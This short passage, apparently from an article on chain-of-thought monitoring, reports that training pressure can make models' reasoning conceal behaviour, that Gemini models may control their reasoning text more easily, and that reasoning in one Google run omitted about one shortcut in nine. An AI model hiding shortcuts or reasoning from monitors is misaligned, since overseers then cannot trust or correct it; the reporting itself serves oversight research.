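The effect may vary between models and training methods. In some other experiments, reasoning has stayed readable despite similar pressure. Cheng notes that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make this kind of concealment easier for them. Even without such pressure, a chain of thought is an incomplete record. When training began in Google's run, the model's reasoning already did not mention one shortcut in nine.
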